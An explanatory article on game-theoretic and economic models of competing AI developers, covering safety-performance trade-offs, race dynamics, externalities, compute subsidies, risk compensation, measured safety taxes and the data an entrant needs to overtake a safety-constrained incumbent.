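# Safety investment and market entry in models of competing AI developers

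## What do economic models of competing AI developers contain?

Economic models of competing AI developers are simplified mathematical descriptions of companies that build AI systems, compete for customers or a research lead, and decide how much effort to put into safety. They belong to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Many of their methods come from older economic work on patent races, where firms spend money to be first with an invention, and on product safety, where firms decide how carefully to make things that can injure people. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early model written for AI, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. In that model, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the competitor with the highest score wins the race, and cutting safety can improve a competitor's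 chance of winning.

Researchers build these models because they worry that a developer that spends time and money on safety may lose ground to one that does not. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says that responsible development can require data collection, testing and research into social effects. It can also mean losing a first-mover advantage, the extra market share or profit that goes to whoever releases first. The paper adds that this advantage does not always exist, since a latecomer can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market. Whether competition lowers safety spending depends on the sizes of such gains and losses, and researchers write them down in a model so that other people can check what follows.

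### Players, choices and payoffs

The players are usually two or more firms of the same kind. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) instead studies an incumbent, which already sells in the market, and an entrant, which is trying to start. Other models describe a supply chain in which one provider supplies a general AI model and downstream firms build products on it.

The models differ in what they let a firm choose. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each set a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the firm chooses only when to release. The formulas that link safety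 to performance also vary widely.

A payoff is what a player receives once everyone has chosen, and for a firm it is normally profit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, writes a downstream firm's profit as

sales − production costs − safety-related costs − access fee − the firm's own safety investment,

where the access fee is what it pays the provider for the AI model. The provider's profit is the sum of those fees, less the cost of running the model and less its own safety investment. Where chance plays a part, the payoff is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

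Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven only by profit, though they say they do not find this plausible. Real companies also contain people who care about what their products do. Askell and colleagues make the assumption because other motives mostly push towards caution, so leaving them out gives something close to a worst case.

### Equilibrium in a two-firm table

Suppose developers A and B sell similar systems, and each must choose high or low safety without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented profits, with A's first in each pair.

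| | B: high safety | B: low safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A: high safety** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A: low safety** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B chooses high safety, A earns 6 with high safety and 8 with low safety, because A can put the effort it saves into a better product that draws customers away from B. If B chooses low safety, A earns 1 with high safety and 3 with low safety. A therefore earns more with low safety whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms choose low safety and earn 3, although each would earn 6 if both chose high safety.

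The pair (low, low) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own choice. The pair (high, high) is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by switching to low. Economists call a game with this ranking of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

The game changes if low safety against a careful rival earns each firm 5 instead of 8, with the other payoffs unchanged. The payoff might be lower because some customers compare the two systems and leave the careless one, which they have no reason to do when both are careless. Against a careful rival, high safety now earns 6 and low safety 5. Against a careless rival, high safety still earns 1 and low safety 3. Each firm does best by matching the other, so this is a coordination game in which (high, high) and (low, low) are both Nash equilibria. Both firms prefer (high, high), but a firm that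 expects its rival to be careless will be careless too.

A fine has a different effect if a careless firm must pay it whatever the rival does. A fine of 3 then reduces the careless firm's payoffs from 8 to 5 and from 3 to 0, so high safety gives the higher payoff in both columns.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game that produces all three cases as p, the probability that an unsafe player loses its winnings, rises. Players follow one of two fixed policies, always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 each. An unsafe player earns 121.6 × (1 − p) against a safe one and 68 × (1 − p) against another unsafe one, while a safe player earns 5.4 against an unsafe one. Below a p of about 0.515, unsafe play by both is the only equilibrium, because 121.6 × (1 − p) exceeds 59. Above about 0.921, safe play by both is the only equilibrium,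 because 68 × (1 − p) is less than 5.4. In between, each policy is the best reply to itself, so either one is an equilibrium when both players follow it.

So far the firms have chosen simultaneously. If A publicly commits to a safety level before B chooses, backward induction solves the game. Turocy and von Stengel (2003) define this method in *Game Theory* as finding the best choice at the last move in each case, taking it as given, and working back to the move before. In the original table, B picks low safety whatever A does, so A compares 1 with 3 and also picks low. With 5 in place of 8, B matches A, so A compares 6 with 3 and picks high. In this second case, moving in turn removes the careless equilibrium, provided that A cannot quietly go back on its commitment. The resulting plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's choice is also its best one at every later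 stage and no player relies on a threat it would refuse to carry out.

Longer games yield to the same procedure. Tsoy's has four stages:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in the safety of its model.
2. The downstream firms bargain with it over access fees.
3. Each downstream firm chooses its own additional safety investment.
4. The downstream firms decide how much to produce.

Tsoy begins with the production decisions, which show what a safer model is worth to each firm, and ends with the provider's investment. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) starts with a regulator that announces a minimum safety standard, which forbids selling a system below a set level of safety. A general developer and a specialist then bargain over how to share revenue, the general developer builds the technology, and the specialist adapts it. If either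 company abstains, both receive nothing.

### Externalities, liability and the choice of benchmark

Whether (low, low) has too little safety depends on the benchmark. The joint-profit benchmark is the pair of choices that maximises the firms' combined profit. In the original table, combined profit is 12 at (high, high), 9 when the firms differ and 6 at (low, low), so the (low, low) equilibrium has too little safety by this benchmark.

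The welfare benchmark is the choice of a planner who counts profits, consumers and, where the model includes them, accident victims. Suppose that each low-safety system is worth 5 more to its users than a high-safety one, say because it refuses fewer requests, and does damage of 1 to bystanders. Adding these differences to profits gives 6 + 10 − 2 = 14 at (low, low), 13 when the firms choose differently and 12 at (high, high), so the planner would choose the equilibrium, (low, low). If the damage is 4 per system, the total at (low, low) drops to 8 and the planner prefers high safety, as the firms would if they acted jointly. The firms behave the same way in both cases because their profits include neither the users' gain nor the bystanders' loss.

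Such effects are externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on others, so the firm leaves them out of its decision. Askell and colleagues use the term for effects on people who are not customers. Their example is a car recall over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Choi and colleagues also count the benefit to consumers that the firm does not capture in its profit.

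Firms can also impose externalities on one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the term "hazard externality" to mean that a laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed adds for the whole industry. Joint profit includes these effects between firms but not effects on the public.

Liability is the part of the harm from an accident that the responsible firm has to pay. In the model of Choi and colleagues, an accident does harm D to society and costs the firm L, which is at most D. If D is 10 and L is 3, the firm leaves the other 7 out of its calculation. The planner counts 10, not 13, because the firm's payment only transfers money. The best size of L depends on the benefits of release as well as on the harm.

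Papers use different benchmarks, so two of them can disagree about whether there is "too little safety" without either being wrong. Gan uses the single research pace that would maximise the laboratories' joint payoff if they all adopted it, and notes that this is not a social optimum because it omits consumers and losses outside the laboratories. Tsoy compares safety investment with both the level that maximises industry profit and the level that maximises welfare in the market. Choi and colleagues define a race to the bottom in two ways. In each, both firms release early, but joint profit (in one definition) or social welfare (in the other) would be highest if neither did.

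### Three meanings of entry

Jagadeesan and colleagues use "enter" in its ordinary sense: a firm enters a market when it starts to sell there. In their model, the market-entry threshold is the smallest amount of training data an entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance. Each company also has a safety constraint, which is the largest safety violation it can have without damaging its reputation. The incumbent's constraint is stricter than the entrant's.

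In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm enters by releasing its system in the first of two periods. Both firms exist from the start and have a technology. A firm that does not enter in the first period tests its system privately and may release it in the second. "Excessive entry" therefore means that too many firms release early, not that the industry contains too many companies.

A firm can also enter by joining a research race, long before it has anything to sell. Few of the race models treat this as a decision. Jensen and colleagues fix the number of competitors and state that their players can neither enter nor fully leave. Gan likewise sets the number of laboratories from outside and then varies it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how the number of firms matters when each divides scarce resources between speed and safety, and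 they also consider a cautious public body that joins the race. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.)

The same safety rule might discourage a new seller, delay a release by an established company, and leave the number of research laboratories unchanged. These effects involve different senses of "entry", so a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

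### Ordinary accidents and shared catastrophes

Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while other agencies continue as before. Tsoy limits the model to errors of this size and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. If an accident would lose the responsible firm customers or lead to fines, the firm has a private reason to spend on safety. Such an accident may even help its rivals.

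A shared catastrophe harms rival developers and the public as well as the developer that causes it. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that begins at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory stood to gain. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each competitor incurs a disaster cost, whoever caused the disaster. In their basic version, every competitor is an independent source of danger. If one has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster and the other has a 50 percent chance, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. The careful developer cannot remove the risk from its rival by spending more on its own safety. In an alternative version, only the winner of the contest can cause a disaster.

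Such a cost can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, each of which may develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate at the expense of safety. The first to succeed receives A and the second receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both incur a cost c. Accelerating alone therefore changes a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If the other country is already accelerating, both incur c either way, so accelerating changes the expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, this term is 2, so a shared cost of 1 leaves a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 3 produces a coordination game.

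The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* does the same calculation with a probability instead of a cost, and calls the coordination version a stag hunt. If winning is worth W, catastrophe is worth −D and a joint pause is worth zero, building alone has a negative expected value once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent when catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

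Models of AI catastrophe contain different kinds of harm. In Choi and colleagues' model, a catastrophic event harms society and the responsible firm, but a rival with a safe system survives and can have the market to itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms' payoffs exclude everyone else's losses, so each firm has a reason to avoid disaster only because it would end its own profits.

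The main types of model combine these ingredients as follows.

| Type of model | What safety is | What entry is | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent and entrant (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | A limit on violations, stricter for the incumbent | Starting to sell | The violating firm, through its reputation |
| Release timing (Choi and colleagues) | Whether the technology proves safe, which testing reveals in part | Releasing in the first period | The responsible firm up to its liability, society for the rest |
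| Research contest (Jensen and colleagues) | Computing power that lowers the chance of disaster | Joining the race, with the number of competitors fixed | Every competitor |
| Choice of speed (Fudenberg and Koh; Gan) | A slower pace, which gives safety work time to catch up | Joining the race, with the number of firms fixed | Every firm, through lost future gains; public losses stay outside the payoffs |
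| Supply chain with competing firms (Tsoy) | Data for safety training | The provider starting to offer its model | The downstream firm whose product fails |
| Supply chain with a safety rule (Laufer and colleagues) | A level that each company can raise at a cost | Taking part instead of abstaining | Nobody explicitly; safety affects revenue and cost |

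## How do the models tie safety to performance?

Every model of competing developers needs an assumption about what a firm gives up to make its system safer. The assumption is usually a single equation, and many of the model's conclusions about competition follow from it.

The plainest version is subtraction. In the 2016 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as Emery, Park and Trager (2022) describe it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,

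performance = capability − safety.

A developer with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4 and loses to one with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The higher score always wins, however small the lead. Chance plays a larger role in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where a country that races at safety level s against a country that pauses gets a boost of (1 − s)/σ, with σ measuring technological uncertainty. Reducing safety therefore helps less when uncertainty is high. If the two countries start level, racing at s = 0.85 raises the chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent when σ is 0.15, but only to about 52 percent when σ is 1.5.

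Other models make the firm divide a resource:

safety compute + performance compute = total compute.

Jagadeesan and colleagues do the same with training data, which a company labels for one aim or the other. Laufer and colleagues instead let a company invest in both attributes and pay a joint cost. A simple example is p² + s² + kps, where p is performance and s is safety. Each unit of safety makes performance more expensive if k is positive and cheaper if k is negative.

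Safety can also take time. A firm that tests before release, as in Choi and colleagues' model, gives up early profit to lower the expected cost of accidents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm chooses how fast its capability grows, up to a maximum speed of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed slower rate. If that rate is 0.4 a year, a firm that starts at the threshold and races at full speed for a year ends up 0.6 above it, and must then pause for a year and a half while the threshold catches up.

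Finally, safety may cost only money. For Tsoy, a safer model reduces the safety-related costs in a firm's profit and is no less useful.

### A race for compute

Jensen and colleagues combine a divided resource with a second link, through which better performance can make safety harder to achieve. Each firm buys computing power at a price r per unit and uses Xp units for performance and Xs units for safety. These produce

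p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the firm is at each task, and α and β measure how fast the results grow with compute. The key parameter is θ, which sets how performance affects safety. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of safety compute produces. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues chose these power laws because neural network performance grows with compute in roughly this way, but they had much less evidence that safety does.

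The firms compete for a prize worth 1. Firm i wins with probability

q = its own performance ÷ the sum of all firms' performance,

so a firm with performance 3 beats a firm with performance 1 three times out of four. Safety is expressed as odds: a firm avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), which is 80 percent when s is 4. In the basic version, σ, the chance that no firm causes a disaster, is the product of these probabilities. (This σ is unrelated to the uncertainty measure above.) A disaster cancels the prize and costs every firm d. The expected payoff is therefore

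σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp).

The equilibrium has no general formula, so Jensen and colleagues compute it numerically. They start from a guess, find each firm's best reply to the others, and repeat until the choices stop changing. They checked their conclusions at many parameter values but did not prove them, so exceptions may exist.

As an invented example, suppose two identical firms have A = 2, B = 1, α = β = 0.5, θ = 1 and d = 0.5, and compute costs 0.016 per unit. In equilibrium, each buys 4 units for safety and 1 for performance. Performance is then 1 and safety is 2 × √4 ÷ 1 = 4. Each firm avoids a disaster with probability 0.8, so the chance that neither causes one is 0.64. Each firm expects to gain 0.32 from the prize, lose 0.18 from disasters and pay 0.08 for compute, for an expected net payoff of 0.06.

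The firms choose less safety than would maximize their joint profit. A rise in σ is worth q + d to the firm that pays for it and the same amount to its rival, so each firm considers only half of the total benefit. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a web explainer of the model, describes safety here as a public good that each firm can free-ride on.

### Cheaper compute and subsidies

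Suppose the price of compute falls to a quarter of its original level. With θ = 1, each firm buys four times as much compute for both safety and performance. Performance doubles and safety stays at 4, so the risk does not change. In general, multiplying both purchases by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical firms, cheaper compute raises safety when θ is below α/β and lowers it when θ is above α/β. With the values above, α/β is 1, and the chance of disaster changes as follows:

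| θ | Compute at 0.016 | Compute at 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 35% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 29% |

(In both columns, risk is lowest at θ = 1.5, because firms buy much less performance when it costs them more safety.)

When a subsidy lowers the price for only one firm, a small subsidy can reduce safety, because the firm spends part of it on performance. If the subsidy is large enough, the other firm can hardly compete, so the favoured firm can win easily while spending heavily on safety. As the favoured firm's price approaches zero, the chance of disaster also approaches zero. This result depends on the prize being fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, the favoured firm would have a reason to keep improving it.

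Governments could rarely afford a subsidy of that size, so Jensen and colleagues also ask who should get a modest one. They make one firm twice as productive as the other in performance, then halve the compute price for one firm or the other. If θ is low, helping the weaker firm is safer, because helping the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. If θ is high, both firms are reluctant to spend on safety, and helping the stronger one relieves the pressure on it. At the highest values of θ, giving no subsidy is safer still. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger firm is better whenever θ is above −1. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some behavioural support for the idea that laggards cut corners, since participants who trailed were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

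Subsidising the more cautious firm can backfire. If caution means believing that safety is hard to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy helps when the rival thinks safety needs almost no investment. If their beliefs differ less, subsidising the rival may be safer. If caution means expecting a disaster to do more harm, subsidising the less cautious firm is better for many parameter values. That firm no longer needs to take risks to keep up, and the cautious firm gives up little safety in response.

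*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, concludes that changing compute prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests that a discount for firms that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

A subsidy for safety compute alone can reduce the risk of disaster, but it can also lead firms to increase performance, which offsets part of the reduction. In the example with θ = 1, suppose a government pays three quarters of the cost of safety compute. Each firm raises its safety compute from 4 units to about 14, and the chance of disaster falls from 36 to 29 percent. Each firm also doubles its performance compute, because the subsidy makes it cheaper to offset the added danger. Had performance stayed the same, the extra safety compute would have reduced the chance of disaster to 22 percent.

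### Risk compensation

This partial loss of a safety gain is called risk compensation, where people or firms take more risk when an activity becomes safer. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring this effect. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

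In the model, a curve shows the highest performance a firm can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough moves the curve outwards. The firm can then keep the same performance with more safety, or move along the new curve to a more powerful and riskier system. For example, if each unit of performance adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, a firm that builds 10 units faces a risk of 20 percent. A breakthrough then halves the risk per unit. If competition pushes the firm to 20 units, the risk is 20 percent again, but if the firm cannot get beyond 15 units at any reasonable cost, the risk falls to 15 percent.

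Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit a performance boundary. Firms that care little about safety may already be at the boundary, in which case a breakthrough makes them safer. Firms that have been holding back can respond by raising performance, so a small breakthrough may not make them any safer. In this model, total risk can rise only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner, a combination Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

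A rise is easier to produce when developers choose between separate versions of a technology. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing for a strategic advantage. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting gives it a chance to learn more, and full knowledge removes the risk of disaster. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity.

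In one of their examples, e is 0.3, the weaker version causes a disaster 5 percent of the time, and one state is ahead. If the most capable version causes a disaster more than about 20 percent of the time, neither state deploys anything unless the laggard catches up, in which case both deploy the weaker version. If the most capable version causes a disaster less than about 17 percent of the time, both states deploy it at every stage.

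Suppose safety research reduces the danger of the most capable version from 22 to 16 percent. With the draft's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. If research reduces the danger to 6 percent, the chance of disaster is about 6 percent, still higher than the roughly 4 percent when the technology was too dangerous to use. These figures assume that the states settle on the least risky equilibrium.

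More enmity between developers never makes this race safer, but it makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals would deploy the dangerous version anyway, so making that version safer changes their behaviour less.

### Is the trade-off real?

Machine-learning researchers measure part of the trade-off as the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

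tax = general test score before safety training − score after it.

The table shows results from 2025 and 2026. A negative tax means safety training improved the score. The tests differ between studies, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Study and training | Unsafe behaviour | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: 32-billion-parameter model, short refusals | 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.4 → 32.5 |
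| Huang and colleagues: same model, reasoned refusals | 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.4 → 56.3 |
| Fu and colleagues: 0.6-billion-parameter model, correcting its own answers | 65.9% → 15.4% | 51.7 → 48.0 |
| Fu and colleagues: 8-billion-parameter model, same method | 27.3% → 1.9% | 84.0 → 86.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues: 8-billion-parameter model, safety training at an earlier stage | 25.4% → 4.9% | 70.3 → 77.1 |
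| *Alignment Pretraining*: 6.9-billion-parameter model, added texts about well-behaved AI | 34% → 9% | 49 → 45 |

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took models already trained to reason step by step and trained them to refuse harmful requests. Training on short, fixed refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the average reasoning score. Training on longer, reasoned refusals lowered the score less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. The earlier reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent, so each kind of training worsened what the other was meant to improve. Huang and colleagues concluded that this trade-off seemed unavoidable when one kind of training follows the other.

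Later experiments suggest that much of the loss comes from the training method. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples reduced one model's score on a mathematics test from 53.4 to 40.4, while a method using the model's own responses gave 54.2. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible reason in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Training a model to copy a fixed answer changes it at every word, although the first few words usually settle whether it refuses or complies. They therefore let the model write its own answer and corrected it mainly where a safer version of the same model would have written something different.

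The average reasoning score then rose for two of their five models and fell for three. The 8-billion-parameter model was one of the two that improved, but its gain came from programming tests, while its mathematics and science scores fell slightly. It also refused 11 percent of harmless requests in one test, up from 0.5 percent, which customers would notice.

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) moved safety training to an earlier stage and combined it with general tasks. In each example, the model had to work out the user's aim, the relevant facts and the likely consequences. The improvement in the table is partly due to the general tasks, which made up three quarters of the prompts. The comparison is fairer after all models had received the same kind of further training. Attacks on the safety-trained model then succeeded 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 10.5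 percent for the most capable alternative, and the two models had almost the same general score. When Zhao and colleagues used only unsafe prompts, successful attacks fell to zero, but the model refused far too much and its general score dropped. This kind of training therefore improved both safety and general performance up to a point, beyond which it improved safety but reduced performance.

Evidence suggests that safety work at the earliest stage of training reduces performance slightly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports average losses of 2 to 4 points, but the comparison used only one trained model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference. *ReSI* (2026) reports broadly preserved abilities in three of four models and larger losses in the fourth.

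Greater ability can also support safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, although later training and copying from other models could weaken safety. Surveys have also shifted on whether safety training must reduce performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume an unavoidable loss.

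These results apply more to chatbots that refuse requests than to the catastrophes in race models. They also come mostly from small models and leave out some of the largest costs. Huang and colleagues' short-refusal training took ten minutes on eight processors, a trivial amount of compute. But companies also pay for safety research and testing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists delay for additional testing as one way a company can lose market share. A technique can therefore put its developer at a disadvantage even if it has no effect on test scores.

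### When safety and performance rise together

If safety and performance are complements, more of one makes the other cheaper or more valuable. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Complementarity corresponds to a low or negative θ in their model, and it changes several conclusions. Cheaper compute makes identical firms safer, so raising its price to slow the race would be a mistake. If every firm can cause a disaster, a modest subsidy should go to the weaker firm. If θ is negative, the extra performance that firms buy after a safety breakthrough makes their systems even safer, so risk compensation no longer cancels the gain.

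The free-rider problem remains because, whatever the value of θ, each of two identical firms ignores the half of the benefit that goes to its rival. Competition may therefore raise safety but still leave it below the level that would maximise joint profit.

A trade-off between safety and performance can also return when a firm decides how to use its system. Jensen and colleagues distinguish performance gained through investment from performance gained through such decisions. Better research may make a self-driving system both more capable and safer, but its maker must still decide whether to allow it only on motorways or also on city streets. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model, knowledge raises the capability a state can deploy and lowers the danger at any given capability, but rivalry can still push the state to deploy the riskiest version it has.

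## How much data does a new developer need to overtake a more constrained incumbent?

A trade-off between safety and performance can help an entrant if it constrains the incumbent more. Policymakers tend to worry about the opposite outcome, in which an incumbent collects more data, trains a better model and wins more users until entrants can't catch up. Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how much training data an entrant needs to match an incumbent that must meet a stricter safety standard, and find that a finite amount can be enough even if the incumbent has unlimited data.

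In *Safety versus performance* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 preprint, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt keep the same five main theorems but word some conclusions more cautiously. They wrote in the preprint that entry by less constrained firms leads to a race to the bottom for safety, but in the journal version they wrote only that it may.

### Two targets and one training set

In the model, a query is a long list of numbers and an answer is a single number. Every query has two ideal answers, one for performance and one for safety. Each is a weighted sum of the numbers in the query, with its own set of weights. For example, if a user asks for dangerous information, the performance answer corresponds to a full reply and the safety answer to a refusal.

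Each company goes through the same steps:

1. It receives a set of queries without answers.
2. It labels a share α of them with the performance answer and the rest with the safety answer. (This α is unrelated to the one in Jensen and colleagues' model.)
3. It fits one linear formula to all the labels by ridge regression. This method minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty stops the formula from following accidents in the training data too closely.
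4. It offers the result to users, who choose the company with the better performance.

A company's performance loss is the average squared difference between its answers and the performance answers, and its safety violation is the same measure taken against the safety answers. The company chooses α and λ to minimize its performance loss while keeping its safety violation at or below a limit, τ. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the incumbent the lower limit because they assume that regulators and the public watch large developers more closely. Both limits are loose enough for a company to label at least half of its data for performance.

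Each company does the best it can with its own data and its own limit, without reacting to the other, so finding the market-entry threshold requires solving two separate optimisation problems, not finding a Nash equilibrium.

### The loss that more data cannot remove

Suppose first that the incumbent has unlimited data. Ridge regression without a penalty then gives an exact blend of the two targets:

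answer = α × performance answer + (1 − α) × safety answer.

For example, a single query might have a performance answer of 10 and a safety answer of 6. If the company's limit on squared distance from the safety answer is 9, it can move at most 3 away from that answer. Its best answer is then 9, a blend with α = 0.75. Its performance loss is (10 − 9)² = 1, and no amount of data will reduce it.

The general case works in the same way. L* is the average squared difference between the two targets, so it measures how strongly the aims conflict. In the example it is 16. For a blend with share α,

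performance loss = (1 − α)² × L*

safety violation = α² × L*.

A company that wants to perform well raises α until its violation reaches the limit, which happens at α = √(τ/L*). Substituting this into the first formula gives the incumbent's unavoidable loss,

G = (√L* − √τ)².

With L* = 16 and τ = 9, G is (4 − 3)² = 1, as before.

The square root of the performance loss is the company's distance from the performance target, and the square root of the safety violation is its distance from the safety target. These distances add up to at least √L*, the distance between the targets. Jagadeesan and colleagues use this inequality to show that no other choice of α and λ gives a lower loss within the limit. If τ is at least L*, the company can give the pure performance answer without breaking its limit, so G is zero.

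### The market-entry threshold

An entrant with no safety constraint labels all its data for performance. It has no unavoidable loss, only the error that comes from having seen too few examples. This error shrinks as a power of the amount of data n:

entrant's loss ∝ n^(−ν).

A higher ν means that the company learns faster from each additional example. With ν = 0.34, the value that Jagadeesan and colleagues use for language models, doubling the data reduces the loss by about 21 percent. The entrant draws level when its loss has fallen to G, so

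market-entry threshold ∝ G^(−1/ν).

The table applies this formula with L* = 1 and ν = 0.34.

| Incumbent's limit τ | Share labelled for performance | Unavoidable loss G | Threshold proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 59 |
| 0.49 | 70% | 0.09 | 1,200 |
| 0.81 | 90% | 0.01 | 760,000 |

The first row is the strictest limit the model allows. From the first row to the last, G falls by a factor of 25 and the threshold rises by a factor of about 13,000. The rise is steep because 1/ν is almost 3. When the incumbent is close to the best possible performance, an entrant needs a very large amount of data to get equally close.

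These figures are useful only for comparing the rows, and even that comparison is approximate. The theorem determines the threshold only up to constants, which depend on the statistical structure of the queries and which Jagadeesan and colleagues do not calculate. The 59 is therefore not a count of training examples, and could stand for 59 thousand or 59 billion.

The threshold is finite only if the incumbent's limit forces it to give up some performance and the two aims are not identical. A weaker conflict makes entry harder. If τ stays at 0.25 while L* falls from 1 to 0.64, G drops to 0.09 and the threshold rises from 59 to 1,200. The threshold reaches 760,000 at L* = 0.36, and no finite amount of data is enough at 0.25 or below. Wider use of training methods that make models safer with less loss of performance would therefore make entry harder, because a constrained incumbent would give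 up less performance and an entrant would gain less from being free of the constraint.

The size of these effects depends heavily on ν, which has two ingredients in the model:

ν = the smaller of 2(1 + γ) and δ + γ.

A high γ means that queries vary mostly along a few main directions. A high δ means that the ideal answers depend mostly on those directions. In either case, a company needs fewer examples to learn how the ideal answers depend on the queries.

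Jagadeesan and colleagues take 0.34 from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who measured how language models' errors shrink as the models and their training data grow. In that study's fitted formula, however, 0.34 is the exponent for model size, not data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, lists the original exponent for data as about 0.28 and re-estimates it at about 0.37. Relaxing τ from 0.25 to 0.81 multiplies the threshold by about 81,000 with the original data exponent and by about 6,600 with the re-estimated one, compared with 13,000 at 0.34. All three values support the claim that a stricter limit on the incumbent makes entry much easier, but the factor is uncertain by an order of magnitude.

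### When the incumbent's data are limited

Real incumbents do not have unlimited data. As an incumbent's number of examples, N, increases, the entrant's threshold grows in proportion to N at first, then to about N^0.75, and finally stops growing. The next table shows this for an incumbent that has a limit of 0.81 and labels 90 percent of its data for performance. L* is 1, ν is 0.34, and every hidden constant is set to 1, so the units are again arbitrary.

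| Incumbent's data | Entrant's threshold | Threshold as a share of incumbent's data |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 5,400 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 30% |
| 1 million | 170,000 | 17% |
| 10 million | 760,000 | 8% |
| 1 billion | 760,000 | 0.08% |

The reason lies in what the safety labels do to the regression. Let k be roughly the number of separate patterns that the fitted formula can follow. A small penalty λ allows many patterns and a large one allows few, but k can never exceed the number of examples. With constants left out, the result that Jagadeesan and colleagues derive then becomes

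performance loss = k^(−ν) + (1 − α)² × L* + (1 − α) × L* × k/N.

The first term is the error from patterns the formula has not learned. The second is the loss from blending the two targets, which equals G when the company is at its limit. The third is overfitting. A flexible formula fits individual safety labels instead of averaging over them, so those labels act like noise with respect to performance.

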